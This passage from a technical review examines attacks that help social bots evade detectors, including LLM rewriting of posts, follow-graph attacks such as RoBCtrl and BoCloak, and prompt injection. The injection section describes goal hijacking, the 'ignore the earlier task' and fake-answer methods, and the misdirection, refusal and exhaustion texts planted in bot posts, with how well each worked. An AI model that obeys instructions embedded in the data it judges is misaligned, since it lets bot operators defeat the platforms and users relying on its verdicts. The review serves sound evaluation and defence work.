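F1 = 2TP / (TP + B + FP).

F1 and accuracy both fall whenever TP falls. But when LLaMA2 rewrote texts using style differences, this detector's accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.689 while its F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.737, so something other than the bots' text must have differed between the clean and attacked runs. Repeated revision lowered the detector's accuracy by 10.5 points if the right starting value is 0.755 and by 19.5 points if it is 0.845, but neither figure is safe to rely on.

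### Confidence under attack

Accuracy can hold up while the detector's stated confidence becomes less reliable. Feng and colleagues measured this by sorting verdicts into ten bins according to the probability that tuned ChatGPT gave its answer. The calibration error is

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

The gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy was about 0.2 without an attack. It rose by 28.4% on average, to roughly 0.26, when the attack combined repeated revision with follow edits. If the model was overconfident, verdicts given with 90% confidence might then be right only about 64% of the time. A platform that automatically suspends accounts above a confidence threshold would have to reset the threshold or accept more mistakes. Because the attack combined two kinds of change, it is unknown how much of the increase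 came from rewriting.

Under the same combined attack, the vote of five still had an accuracy of 0.894 when ChatGPT made the changes and 0.850 when LLaMA2 did. A team that monitored only accuracy might miss the problem in the ChatGPT case.

### Small untuned models lose more

Orenstein and Birman had each of their three models rewrite the bots' posts using each of four strategies, then tested each model as a detector on all twelve sets of rewrites. The table shows the share of bots caught (TPR) for Llama and Gemma. Without an attack, the rate was 0.993 for Llama and 0.865 for Gemma.

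| Strategy | Llama detects, Mistral writes | Llama detects, Llama writes | Llama detects, Gemma writes | Gemma detects, Mistral writes | Gemma detects, Llama writes | Gemma detects, Gemma writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.851 | 0.264 | 0.309 | 0.446 |
| Imitation | 0.847 | 0.926 | 0.968 | 0.194 | 0.534 | 0.349 |
| Feature guidance | 0.648 | 0.731 | 0.967 | 0.065 | 0.226 | 0.376 |
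| Repeated revision | 0.808 | 0.897 | 0.931 | 0.227 | 0.224 | 0.212 |

Both detectors missed the most bots when Mistral rewrote the posts with feature guidance. Llama's misses rose from 7 to 352 per 1,000 bots, and Gemma's rose from 135 to 935.

The same strategy had almost no effect on Llama when Gemma wrote the posts. Averaged over the three writers, the plain zero-shot request was slightly more effective against Llama than feature guidance (0.770 versus 0.782), and imitation was the least effective (0.914). An operator attacking Llama would gain more from trying several writers than from using a more elaborate procedure. Mistral was the most effective writer overall, even though it caught only 45 of 1,000 bots as a detector.

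Llama's zero-shot rewrites reduced the TPR of the Llama detector to 0.677, lower than Mistral's or Gemma's rewrites did. These results don't support the idea that a model detects its own writing.

Rewriting can also make bots easier to detect. When Gemma rewrote the posts by repeated revision, Mistral's true positive rate (TPR) rose from 0.045 to 0.314, which means it detected 269 more bots. Orenstein and Birman attribute Mistral's higher accuracy under attack to its tendency to answer "human", but that tendency would keep the TPR low. The rewriting must have made those bots' posts more like the ones Mistral classifies as automated.

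### How much of the loss is the attack

Orenstein and Birman summarise the damage as about 10% for Llama and 35% for Gemma, but their averages show smaller losses in accuracy, about 6 percentage points for Llama (0.908 to 0.846) and 29 for Gemma (0.893 to 0.605).

Llama's 6-point drop is hard to distinguish from drift. In the re-test six months later, without any attack, the model scored 0.849 and its TPR had fallen to 0.840. The average TPR over the twelve attacks was 0.836. In seven of the twelve, Llama caught more of the rewritten bots than of the original bots in the re-test.

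Gemma's loss is too large for this explanation. Its TPR was 0.649 in the re-test but averaged 0.286 under attack, and even the mildest attack lowered it to 0.534. Llama's worst-case loss is also too large, since its TPR of 0.648 was 19 points below the re-test. With 1,000 bots, chance differences in which accounts were chosen would typically move either rate by about 1.5 points or less.

Llama's false positive rate (FPR) also suggests that the clean and attacked runs differed in more than the bots' posts. Nobody rewrote the human accounts, and the temperature was zero, so the FPR should have stayed at 0.177, as it did in the same study's prompt injection tests. Across the rewriting tests, it ranged from 0.118 to 0.176.

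Changes in the FPR affect accuracy. When Gemma rewrote the posts by imitation, Llama's TPR fell from 0.993 to 0.968, but its accuracy rose from 0.908 to 0.925, entirely because it falsely accused fewer of the untouched human accounts. If the FPR had stayed at 0.177, accuracy would have fallen to 0.896. With the FPR held fixed, Llama's accuracy falls by an average of 7.8 points over all twelve attacks.

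Part of that could still be drift. To measure the attack properly, the team would have to run the clean and rewritten accounts through the same model files in the same session, and repeat the clean run to see how much the result varies without any rewriting. For Llama, the evidence shows that a well-chosen rewrite can hide many bots, but not that an average one hides any.

### Why the two studies disagree

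Rewriting barely affects the detector in one study, but the detector in the other misses 93% of rewritten bots. Part of this gap arises because one study measures accuracy and the other measures TPR. Bots made up roughly half of Feng and colleagues' test set, so if the verdicts on humans stayed the same, the vote's largest accuracy loss, 4.9 points, would equal a TPR loss of nearly 10 points. That is still far less than the 80 points of TPR that Gemma lost.

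The detectors also used different evidence. Orenstein and Birman's prompt consists mostly of posts, which the attack replaced. Feng and colleagues replaced one self-description. Their metadata predictor doesn't use it, and the two neighbour predictors use it alongside other, labelled accounts. An attacker has to change the majority of five votes, and the self-description can't affect at least one of them.

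*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) isolates this effect in a simpler system without a language model. Katyal used 2,432 Twitter accounts to train one classifier on text features and another on account history and profile data. A script then edited the bots' posts to match human posts in number of links, hashtags and mentions, and removed long runs of capitals and repeated punctuation. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random bot a higher bot score than a random human, so 0.5 is random guessing. The history classifier's AUC was essentially unchanged.

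The second result is true almost by definition, because the history classifier doesn't read the posts. Even before the attack, the text added little, since history alone scored 0.977 and both kinds of evidence together scored 0.981. A detector that relies this much on history could lose all its text features and hardly get worse. The script also didn't change the wording of the posts. When Katyal moved the text features themselves towards human values, the text classifier's score fell to 0.466, which is worse than guessing.

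Tuning is a second possible cause of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts, which may have made it rely on signs of automation that survive a change of style. Orenstein and Birman's models had only general associations from their original training with how a bot sounds, and rewriting posts in a "legitimate" tone directly changes how they sound. Model size may also matter. Orenstein and Birman's detectors have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of the ChatGPT model that Feng and colleagues used.

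Neither study varies any of these factors alone. Feng and colleagues also tuned Mistral-7B. Attacking that version would have helped separate the effects of tuning and size, but their attack table covers only the ChatGPT detectors.

None of the three explains why Llama's average TPR fell by 16 points and Gemma's by 58, when both models had the same prompt and posts, similar sizes and no tuning. One possible reason is that Llama was more likely to answer "bot" from the start, as its higher FPR shows. A typical bot may have been far above Llama's threshold for that answer but only just above Gemma's, so the same rewrite moved more bots below Gemma's. The probabilities behind the one-word answers would settle this, but Orenstein and Birman recorded only the answers.

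### Writing posts from scratch

An operator doesn't have to start from old spam. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, built a system that writes new posts in the style of a particular person, then trained detectors on the results. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads up to ten of a user's past conversations and writes a short persona, including the topics the user likes and dislikes.
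2. A search tool finds the five past threads most similar to the current one. The team left this step out for half of the experimental conditions.
3. A second model receives this material and the current thread, and writes the message it expects the user to post there, at about the length of the real one.
4. The team pairs the generated message with the real one and trains a classifier to tell them apart.

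The study applied this process to Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and obtained 263,594 pairs. The process goes through its steps once, and the writing model never receives the trained detector's scores, so the study doesn't test an operator who keeps revising against the latest detector.

The best classifier, another version of RoBERTa, reached an AUC of 0.969 on single messages. Three general-purpose tools for spotting machine-written text, which need no training on such data, reached only 0.646 to 0.681. Better imitations were harder to detect. The RoBERTa classifier's AUC was 0.986 when the writing model had no past threads to copy from and 0.953 when it did. It was also slightly lower for text from a 235-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one (0.961 against 0.978). For messages below 50 characters, which contain less text to analyze, the AUC dropped to 0.920.

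Fox8-23, the collection of real accounts on which TRACE-Bot did well, was a harder test because none of the classifiers had trained on it. On single messages, the team's three classifiers built on pretrained language models scored only 0.714 to 0.722, and a fourth that used hand-designed linguistic features scored 0.602. A classifier trained on MultiSocial, a dataset made mainly by rephrasing existing posts, scored 0.974 on its own kind of data but only 0.582 on Fox8-23, so learning to detect paraphrases evidently isn't enough to detect a real botnet.

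A platform wants to judge accounts, and an account has many messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the message scores for each account, which raised their best model's AUC on Fox8-23 to 0.989. Averaging only 20 messages gave about 0.97. It would have given about 0.995 if errors on different messages were independent and the scores normally distributed, so errors on the same account's messages are partly correlated. Even so, a rewriting method that fools a detector on most single posts may fail over a whole timeline.

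Such traces can build up through repeated wording. Feng and colleagues noticed that their rewriting models overused the word "regular" in attempts to make an account sound like an ordinary person. Wording like this is unremarkable in one profile but noticeable when it recurs across 500.

The high scores may overstate how well the classifiers would catch today's bots, because the bots in Fox8-23 had posted messages that revealed the language model behind them and they predate the current generation of models. Since the classifiers detect machine-written text rather than bots, they would flag a person who uses a language model to polish every post and miss a bot that copies posts from people.

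### The message has to survive

A rewrite helps the operator only if the post still serves its purpose. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 (very different) to 4 (very similar). They conclude that the rewrites generally preserved the content, and that rewriting by style differences was the most faithful strategy. Greater faithfulness did not consistently help or hinder evasion. Rewriting by style differences reduced the accuracy of the vote of five more than any other strategy when ChatGPT was the writer, but less than any other when LLaMA2 was.

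The printed examples are less reassuring than the averages. Imitation turned a slogan about money into the profile of a London-based financial journalist, with an employer and contact details that appear to come from one of the retrieved human accounts. Every strategy translated a Spanish self-description into English, so a bot meant for Spanish speakers would have lost its audience. Imitation also rewrote an angry political text as a call for love and kindness, removing its slogans about a death toll.

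Many of the rewrites also run to several hundred characters. Twitter limited self-descriptions to 160 characters and ordinary posts to 280, so an operator couldn't have published these rewrites unchanged. Feng and colleagues didn't require the rewrites to fit those limits.

A similarity score is a weak test of whether a rewritten post still serves its purpose. A spam post has to keep its link and still get clicks, and a political post has to leave readers with the same claim. Two texts on the same subject can score well for similarity even when one has lost the link. Trokhymovych and colleagues found links in 4.2% of real messages but only 0.6% of generated ones. Their system had no link to promote, so the result doesn't show an attack failing, but it suggests that a model imitating people will tend to leave links out unless the operator insists on them.

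Orenstein and Birman do not report checking whether the rewritten posts kept their meaning. This omission matters most for feature guidance, their strongest attack, because it directs the writing model's attention to the topic of the post, and a model can follow that instruction by changing the topic. Some of the 352 bots that Llama missed in the worst case may therefore have stopped promoting what they were built to promote.

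A rewritten account is useful to its operator only if it passes the detector and keeps its message. If a quarter of the rewritten accounts had lost their message, and this were unrelated to passing, 264 of the 352 that passed would still be useful. The number would probably be lower in practice, because removing the spam also removes evidence against the account, which makes it more likely to pass.

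## Changing follows, profile and activity

Rewriting a bot's posts does not change its connections, which were the most informative input to the tuned ChatGPT detector on TwiBot-20. To change them, an operator has to alter whom the bot follows, get other accounts to follow it, or start a new account with better connections. Most research on such changes concerns graph neural networks (GNNs).

### How one follow can change a verdict

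A GNN starts with a list of numbers for each account, which it computes from the profile and posts. Each layer of the network then mixes an account's numbers with those of its neighbours. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ROBCTRL*, write one layer as

new h(v) = σ( h(v) ⊕ AGG{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v } ),

where h(v) is the list for account v, AGG summarises the neighbours' lists (for example by averaging them), ⊕ combines the two, and σ is a simple non-linear function. A second layer brings in the neighbours' neighbours.

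A simplified version has one number per account, a bot score from 0 to 1, and averages the account's score with its neighbours' scores. Suppose a bot scores 0.8 on its own profile and posts, and follows three accounts that score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. If the detector labels anything above 0.5 as a bot, it catches this one:

(0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.55.

If the bot unfollows the account at 0.9, the average falls to 1.3 / 3 = 0.43. If it instead keeps all three and follows a person who scores 0.1, the average is 2.3 / 5 = 0.46. Either change makes the bot pass as human.

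If n accounts have an average score of m, following an account with score s changes the average by (s − m)/(n + 1), and unfollowing it changes the average by (m − s)/(n − 1). With 40 accounts in the average instead of four, following the same person would lower it only from 0.55 to 0.54. Bots with few connections should therefore be the easiest to disguise, although a real GNN learns how to weigh its inputs and can behave less predictably.

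### Follows suggested by a language model

Feng and colleagues asked LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT to choose which accounts a bot should follow or unfollow. To add a follow, the model read information on five randomly chosen accounts and picked the one that would make the bot look most human. To remove a follow, it picked one of the accounts the bot already followed.

The table shows results on TwiBot-20 for BotRGCN, the graph network, and for the vote of five ChatGPT-based predictors. The number of bots caught is an estimate from the published accuracy and F1 scores on 1,183 test accounts. It equals half the number of errors multiplied by F1/(1 − F1).

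| Change | Chosen by | BotRGCN accuracy | Bots BotRGCN caught (approx.) | Vote of five accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.737 | 510 | 0.899 |
| Add a follow | LLaMA2 | 0.731 | 580 | 0.867 |
| Remove a follow | LLaMA2 | 0.653 | 530 | 0.863 |
| Add and remove | LLaMA2 | 0.596 | 280 | 0.868 |
| Add, remove and rewrite text | LLaMA2 | 0.571 | 330 | 0.850 |
| Add a follow | ChatGPT | 0.715 | 480 | 0.879 |
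| Remove a follow | ChatGPT | 0.642 | 360 | 0.864 |
| Add and remove | ChatGPT | 0.632 | 470 | 0.878 |
| Add, remove and rewrite text | ChatGPT | 0.641 | 360 | 0.894 |

Feng and colleagues report that removing a follow lowered accuracy by an average of 5.0% across detectors, while adding one lowered it by 2.5%. The drops calculated from their published scores are 4.4 and 1.7 percentage points. They suggest that spotting an incriminating follow is easier than finding a helpful one among five random accounts.

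But lower accuracy did not always mean better evasion. When LLaMA2 removed follows, BotRGCN caught slightly more bots than before, but its accuracy fell by more than eight points because it wrongly flagged about 120 more people. Changing a bot's follows can affect verdicts on the people connected to it, because a GNN uses information from neighbouring accounts, but 120 is surprisingly many for one unfollow per bot. As in the rewriting tests, the clean and attacked runs may have differed in some other way.

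The lowest accuracy, 0.571, has the same problem. BotRGCN caught about 330 bots in that test, but it caught only 280 when LLaMA2 changed the follows without changing the text.

Follow edits alone lowered the accuracy of the five-predictor vote by 2.0 to 3.6 points. Adding them to LLaMA2's text revisions lowered it no further than the revisions alone did. The voting rule explains some of this resistance. Three of the five predictors don't use the neighbours, and three votes are a majority, so a changed follow can affect the verdict only when those three disagree.

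### RoBCtrl: a group of bots that learns whom to connect to

Feng and colleagues changed one or two follows per bot and used no feedback from a detector to choose them. RoBCtrl, the attack that Yang and colleagues developed, coordinates 200 accounts and trains against a surrogate:

1. The attacker takes control of 150 existing bots. Of these, 100 are simple automated accounts and 50 are "cyborgs" with fuller profiles and more connections.
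2. A diffusion model generates 50 more. It takes the numbers that describe a real user, adds random noise, and uses a trained network to remove the noise. The result is a slightly altered copy of the user.
3. Three learning agents, one for each type of bot, each propose a connection between one of their bots and a target account. The program picks one of the three proposals.
4. A surrogate GNN judges the target. The agents receive a reward of +1 if the verdict is wrong and −1 if it is right, and over many rounds they learn which connections produce wrong verdicts.
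5. The attacker adds the chosen connections to the network, and six kinds of GNN classify the accounts.

The attacker does not know the real detector's design or parameters, but can see every post, profile and connection on the network, and the correct labels of some accounts. It can add connections only from bots it controls. On TwiBot-20, it could add up to 4% of the existing number of connections, which is roughly 9,100 in total or about 46 for each bot it controlled.

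The damage on TwiBot-20 depended heavily on the detector. GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell from 85.5% accuracy to 54.1%. GraphSAGE, which uses only a sample of each account's neighbours, fell from 85.4% to 84.0%. Yang and colleagues think the sampling discarded most of the added connections.

The generated accounts added little to the drop in accuracy. Averaged over the six detectors, the simple bots alone lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. Adding the cyborgs lowered it by another 4.4 points, and adding the generated accounts by only 1.1 more. The diffusion model outputs numbers, so an operator would still have to create a profile and posts that produced them.

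Yang and colleagues also ran the attack on two smaller networks: Cresci-15, an older dataset with about 2.7 connections per account, and MGTAB, which has about 167. The six detectors lost an average of 41 points on Cresci-15 and only 2 on MGTAB. This fits the averaging example, and Yang and colleagues give the same explanation, that a few new connections hardly matter among so many old ones.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the same attack lowered the detectors' scores by an average of 15 points on Cresci-15 and 13 on MGTAB, which undermines that explanation. The first experiment used a single random seed, so chance may have strongly affected its results.

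Two of the detectors also had little accuracy to lose on MGTAB in the first experiment. They scored 73.0% and 72.4% before the attack, and labelling every account human would score about 73.1%. The larger version of the dataset, MGTAB-Large, has the same labelled accounts, so the same baseline applies. On it, the attack lowered the accuracy of five of the six detectors by only 10 to 12 points, but this left them between 70.8% and 72.2%, as one would expect if they had almost stopped catching bots.

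The agents earn the reward in step 4 for any wrong verdict on a target, so they gain as much from getting a person flagged as a bot as from getting a bot classified as human. Some of the measured damage would therefore not help an operator who only wants to keep bots online, but Yang and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately.

### BoCloak: copying a bot that the detector missed

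*BoCloak* (Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to changes around a single bot. The bot can follow anyone, but the attacker can't make a person follow it back and can't change connections between other accounts. The attacker has the network and the correct labels the detector was trained on, but can't query the detector. It learns about the detector's verdicts only by watching which accounts the platform removes.

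The attack looks for a bot that has already escaped detection and copies it. To find a suitable one, it compares accounts by their neighbourhoods, using a method called optimal transport. Each neighbour has a weight, which is larger for old and well-connected accounts. The distance between two neighbourhoods is the lowest total cost of matching the weight in one with the weight in the other:

D = min Σ P(i,j) × C(i,j).

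Here C(i,j) is the difference between neighbour i of the first account and neighbour j of the second, and P(i,j) is the amount of weight matched between them. All the weight on both sides must be matched, so two accounts are close if each neighbour of one has a similar counterpart among the neighbours of the other.

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. It learns the cost C from labelled accounts, so that bots the detector misses end up nearer to humans than bots it catches.
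2. For every bot, it computes a margin, which is the distance to the nearest human minus the distance to the nearest other bot.
3. It selects bots that have a small margin and that the detector has labelled human. These serve as templates, and the attack limits how often it reuses each one.
4. It copies the template's profile features to the new bot, apart from those that depend on time, such as account age.
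5. It copies the template's most important connections, up to the permitted number.

Mukherjee and colleagues prefer escaped bots to real people as templates because a bot's connections are more likely to suit promotion or coordination.

The paper says that the transport plan P identifies which connections to copy in step 5, but its formulas imply otherwise. The algorithm ranks the template's neighbours by the total weight matched from each, Σⱼ P(i,j). All of a neighbour's weight has to be matched, so this total equals its initial weight. Step 5 therefore picks old, well-connected neighbours regardless of the plan. Optimal transport still helps to choose the template. Without the part of the training that shapes the margin, the attack's success rate against BotRGCN on TwiBot-22 dropped from 94% to 22% when five changes were allowed.

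The main test used 50 bots that the detector had classified correctly and let the attacker change one connection for each. The table gives the percentage of those bots that passed as human on TwiBot-22, with and without the constraints on the attacker. The first four attacks are older, general-purpose methods for fooling GNNs.

| Attack | GAT, no constraints | GAT, constrained | BotRGCN, no constraints | BotRGCN, constrained |
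|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 81.2 | 13.5 | 79.8 | 9.3 |
| FGA | 73.8 | 12.3 | 71.9 | 4.0 |
| PR-BCD | 73.9 | 13.5 | 75.8 | 8.7 |
| GOttack | 82.1 | 11.4 | 84.3 | 6.9 |
| BoCloak | 95.3 | 94.4 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The four older attacks worked well only when they could make changes that a bot operator can't, so a platform that tested its detector with unconstrained attacks would greatly overestimate the danger from them. BoCloak kept its success rate under the constraints, and three add-on defences for GNNs never brought that rate below 83% against BotRGCN on this dataset.

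The one changed follow probably did not cause all of this effect. BoCloak copies the template's profile before it changes any connection, while FGA, for example, changed only connections. With a budget of one change, BoCloak also considers only templates that have at most one connection. A detector that classifies such an isolated account as human has probably relied on the profile. A test that copied the profile and left the follows unchanged would show how much each contributes, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't report one. They also list fixed account features as an assumption of the study, which contradicts step 4.

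The attack also uses more information than the stated threat model allows. The program chooses templates based on the detector's verdicts, then checks whether each altered bot passes and records the successes. An operator could only approximate this by watching which accounts are suspended. BotRGCN's F1 score on TwiBot-22 was only 0.58 before the attack, so the program may have had many missed bots to copy, and a better detector would leave fewer.

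### Bots with convincing connections from the start

An operator can run an account that interacts like a person from its first day, instead of repairing one that already looks suspicious. BotSim-24 simulates this with 1,000 bots that run on language models, alongside 1,907 human accounts. The bots average about 19 connections each and the humans about 59. In Cresci-15 the bots average 0.22, so a detector could find many of them just by looking for isolated accounts.

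Mukherjee and colleagues describe the BotSim bots as highly human-like and hard to identify from account features alone. But in their own clean tests, five GNNs trained on the dataset reached F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.42 to 0.58 on TwiBot-22, so the bots were not hard to catch overall. TRACE-Bot, the detector described earlier, also classified 99% of BotSim accounts correctly from profile data alone. The simulated bots may fool a detector trained on older bots, but they evidently leave patterns that a detector can learn.

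BoCloak got 58% of the BotSim bots past BotRGCN by changing one connection, and 93% by changing three. This fits the averaging example for bots with many neighbours. But one change got 89% of them past GAT, so dense connections alone don't protect a detector.

### What an operator could really change

Following and unfollowing are the most realistic of these changes, because the operator can do both without anyone's agreement. RoBCtrl's 46 new connections per bot are feasible if they are follows, though following many accounts in a short time could look automated.

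Followers are harder to get and may also be more valuable evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the bots BotRGCN missed on TwiBot-22 were more likely to have human followers than the bots it caught. They conclude that a single human follower can mislead the detector in 81.5% of cases, but they base this on a comparison of existing accounts. Bots that attract human followers may also have better profiles and posts, so the follower may not be what misled the detector.

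BoCloak's rule against human follow-backs doesn't cover bots. If a template has bot followers, the program makes those bots follow the new account, even though they may belong to someone else. It also sets the new account's age features to plausible values, which an operator can't do to an existing account.

Neither graph attack changes when a bot posts. Doing so would not affect Orenstein and Birman's detector, because its prompt contains no posting times, but it could affect a detector such as TRACE-Bot, which uses the order of posts, retweets and replies.

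### The same connections as text

RoBCtrl and BoCloak attacked only graph networks, so their success rates can't be applied to a language model that reads a list of neighbours in its prompt. Because a language model doesn't have to average the list, it might ignore one odd follow among many, or give a single well-known account far more weight than an average would.

The only direct evidence here comes from Feng and colleagues. Their predictor that lists neighbours in random order lost 1.2 to 2.7 points of accuracy when the follows changed, while BotRGCN lost up to 14 points under the same changes. The prompt includes at most five neighbours, so if a bot follows many accounts, the changed follow may never have appeared in it. The predictor's resistance may therefore come from sampling, as Yang and colleagues suggest for GraphSAGE, and a prompt that lists every neighbour might be less resistant.

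The printed prompts supply labels for the neighbours. Without these labels, the model would also have to judge the neighbours from their profiles and posts. An operator who runs several bots that follow each other writes the profiles and posts for all of them, and could make the whole group look human.

The follow edits in that study were also mild. An operator could train RoBCtrl's agents against an open language model instead of a GNN, or copy the profile and follows of a bot that has survived for months. Copying such a bot requires no knowledge of the detector, so a platform should probably test that attack first against a language model.

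## Instructions to the model placed inside an account's posts

An operator can write a post telling the detector's model what to answer, instead of rewriting the bot's spam or changing its follows to make it look more human. This is prompt injection, and in Orenstein and Birman's tests it hid more bots from the two working detectors than any rewrite did.

### Why a post can act as an instruction

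The model receives the builder's instructions and the account's posts as one continuous text, and predicts a likely continuation from all of it. Nothing in this process restricts instructions to the detector's builder. The model answers the builder's question because it was trained to respond to requests, and it may respond the same way to a request in one of the account's posts. Developers mark which part of the input came from whom and train models to give some parts more authority. This makes models more likely to follow the right instructions but doesn't guarantee it, and Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

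Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, showed that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3 abandon its assigned task. They studied goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model do something else, such as print a chosen phrase, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it reveal the application's hidden instructions. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they also found that models were very sensitive to escape characters and delimiters, the symbols that separate parts of a text. A bot operator would want goal hijacking, because prompt leaking is of little use to someone who never sees the detector's replies.

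In those tests the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, extended the idea to text that the application collects from elsewhere, and named this indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, among other systems, and compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code. They wrote that an attacker could plant an injection in a social media post or email one to an automated spam filter. A bot detector is an even easier target in one respect, because the platform brings the bot operator's posts to the model. Greshake and colleagues also point out that the attack takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model.

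### The injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a formal definition. An application has a target task, made up of an instruction s and data x, and returns the model's response f(s ⊕ x). The attacker has an injected task with its own instruction s′ and data x′. A prompt injection changes x so that the application carries out the injected task instead of the target task:

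x̃ = A(x, s′, x′), and the application returns f(s ⊕ x̃).

A is the attacker's method for combining x, s′ and x′. The simplest method is concatenation, x̃ = x ⊕ s′ ⊕ x′. For a bot detector, x is the account's profile and posts, and s′ is the instruction the account's operator adds. The data for that instruction, x′, is often unnecessary because the operator always wants the same one-word answer. In Orenstein and Birman's detector, the prompt's closing instruction then comes after the injected text.

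Liu and colleagues describe three additions that can strengthen the simple method. The attacker can insert a special character, such as a line break, to suggest that the data has ended. The attacker can also tell the model to ignore its earlier task, or add a fake answer to the original question so that the model treats that task as finished. A combined attack uses all three.

They tested these attacks on ten models and seven tasks, including spam detection and hate speech detection. Each task served both as the target and as the injected task, which gave 49 pairs. The main measure was the model's score on the injected task while under attack. On GPT-4, adding the injected task with nothing before it scored 0.62 on average, adding a line break first scored 0.66, an order to disregard the original task 0.65, and a fake answer to it 0.70. The combined attack scored higher than all of these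 on GPT-4 and averaged 0.62 over the ten models. The ten-model average understates how often models switched tasks, because a model can attempt the injected task and get it wrong. When the team compared each response with the one the same model gave to the injected task alone, the average match was 0.78.

Marking the builder's instruction and the data as separate roles was not enough to protect GPT-4, which received the instruction in a system message and the data in a user message. Larger models also tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success, but this is based on only ten models, and the sizes of several commercial ones are estimates.

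The definition is a little awkward for a bot detector, because the operator wants the model to answer the original question wrongly, not to answer a different one. If the model replies "Human", it may have followed the injected instruction or made an ordinary mistake. Liu and colleagues addressed the same problem in spam detection by attacking messages whose true label was the opposite of the one the attacker wanted. Orenstein and Birman go further and count an attack as successful only if the detector caught the same bot before the attack.

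### Three injections against a bot detector

Orenstein and Birman tested three kinds of injected text. What they call reasoning injection misdirects the model with an instruction not to label the account a bot. Refusal injection is meant to make the model treat bot detection as unsafe, so that its safety training blocks the task. Exhaustion injection is an instruction to produce endless output, so that the model runs out of room for a verdict.

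The team added each text to the 1,000 bot accounts and left the 1,000 human accounts unchanged. The table gives accuracy on all 2,000 accounts and the number of bots caught.

| Injection | Llama accuracy | Llama bots caught | Gemma accuracy | Gemma bots caught | Mistral accuracy | Mistral bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.908 | 993 | 0.893 | 865 | 0.520 | 45 |
| Misdirection | 0.473 | 123 | 0.461 | 1 | 0.505 | 15 |
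| Refusal | 0.569 | 314 | 0.471 | 21 | 0.620 | 245 |
| Exhaustion | 0.421 | 19 | 0.468 | 16 | 0.526 | 57 |

Under exhaustion, Llama's TPR fell from 0.993 to 0.019, so it missed nearly every bot. Its accuracy fell less, from 0.908 to 0.421, because accuracy also includes verdicts on human accounts, which the attack didn't touch. Of Llama's 842 correct verdicts, 823 were on human accounts. Under misdirection, Gemma's TPR fell to 0.001.

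Orenstein and Birman report that the three injections reduced these two models' accuracy by an average of 46–48% in relative terms, but the average number of bots caught fell by 85% for Llama and 99% for Gemma. Differences between the attacks are also hard to see from accuracy alone. Orenstein and Birman describe misdirection and exhaustion as equally effective against Llama, but Llama caught more than six times as many bots under misdirection as under exhaustion.

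These results are easier to interpret than the rewriting results. The false positive rate stayed the same in every test, so accuracy changed only because the number of bots detected changed. The effect is also far too large for drift to explain, since Llama still detected 840 bots in the attack-free test six months later.

Without an attack, the operator with 500 accounts would expect three or four to pass Llama. About 343 would pass with the refusal injection, the weakest of the three against Llama, and about 490 with the exhaustion injection. The strongest rewrite would get only about 176 through. An injection also takes much less effort than a rewrite, because it adds only one text to each account.

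The detector wasn't completely unprotected either, since Liu and colleagues classify a closing instruction like the one in its prompt as a defence.

The position of the injection in the test may favour the attacker. In the prompt that Orenstein and Birman print, the injection comes after all the posts and directly before the closing question. An operator chooses what to post but not the order in which the platform's script lists the posts, so a real injection might land in the middle of 200 other posts. Orenstein and Birman didn't compare injections at different positions.

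### Why Mistral looks robust

Mistral's accuracy rose by an average of three percentage points under injection, and Orenstein and Birman call it "paradoxically most robust". But Mistral caught so few bots without injection that missing all of those would lower its accuracy by only 2.3 points. Misdirection lowered its accuracy by just 1.5 points, but made Mistral miss two-thirds of the bots it had caught before.

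The refusal injection had the opposite effect, raising the number of bots Mistral caught from 45 to 245. Orenstein and Birman observed that Mistral tended to respond to both the original task and the injected one, and they take this as a sign of robustness. It could be robustness if the replies included a correct verdict. But a refusal to help with "bot detection" contains the word "bot", so a program that searched the reply for that word would count the refusal as a catch. The model may also have found the strange text suspicious. The raw replies would show which explanation is right.

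### How to count an answer that is neither "Bot" nor "Human"

This problem affects the other two models as well, because Orenstein and Birman give no rule for scoring a refusal or an endless reply. A better test would report three shares for the bot accounts:

caught + passed as human + no valid verdict = 1.

The TPR gives only the share of bots caught. Under the refusal injection, Llama caught 314 bots and missed 686, but the published figures don't show how many of the 686 it labelled "Human" and how many it refused to classify. If it labelled them all "Human", the attack fully succeeded on them. If it refused them all, a platform that sent accounts without a verdict to a human reviewer wouldn't have let any of them through automatically.

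The number of such reviews may be manageable. If 10% of accounts were bots and all of them carried the refusal injection, at most 69 of every 1,000 accounts would need a review for this reason. With the same share of bots, Llama already wrongly flags about 159 people per 1,000 accounts. The platform would also need to know how many human accounts get no valid verdict in ordinary use, for instance because the model refuses to process accounts that discuss violence.

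Liu and colleagues include a check for invalid answers among the defences they study, but its main weakness, they point out, is that it can't catch an attack that produces a valid answer. Misdirection should therefore worry a platform most of the three injections, even though exhaustion did the most damage to Llama. Misdirection aims for the answer "Human", which looks the same as a verdict on a real person. The exhaustion example that Orenstein and Birman print makes the model repeat a word that is neither "Bot" nor "Human". A strict check would reject that reply, and a limit on reply length would stop it from running on.

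### Forged authority against a newer model

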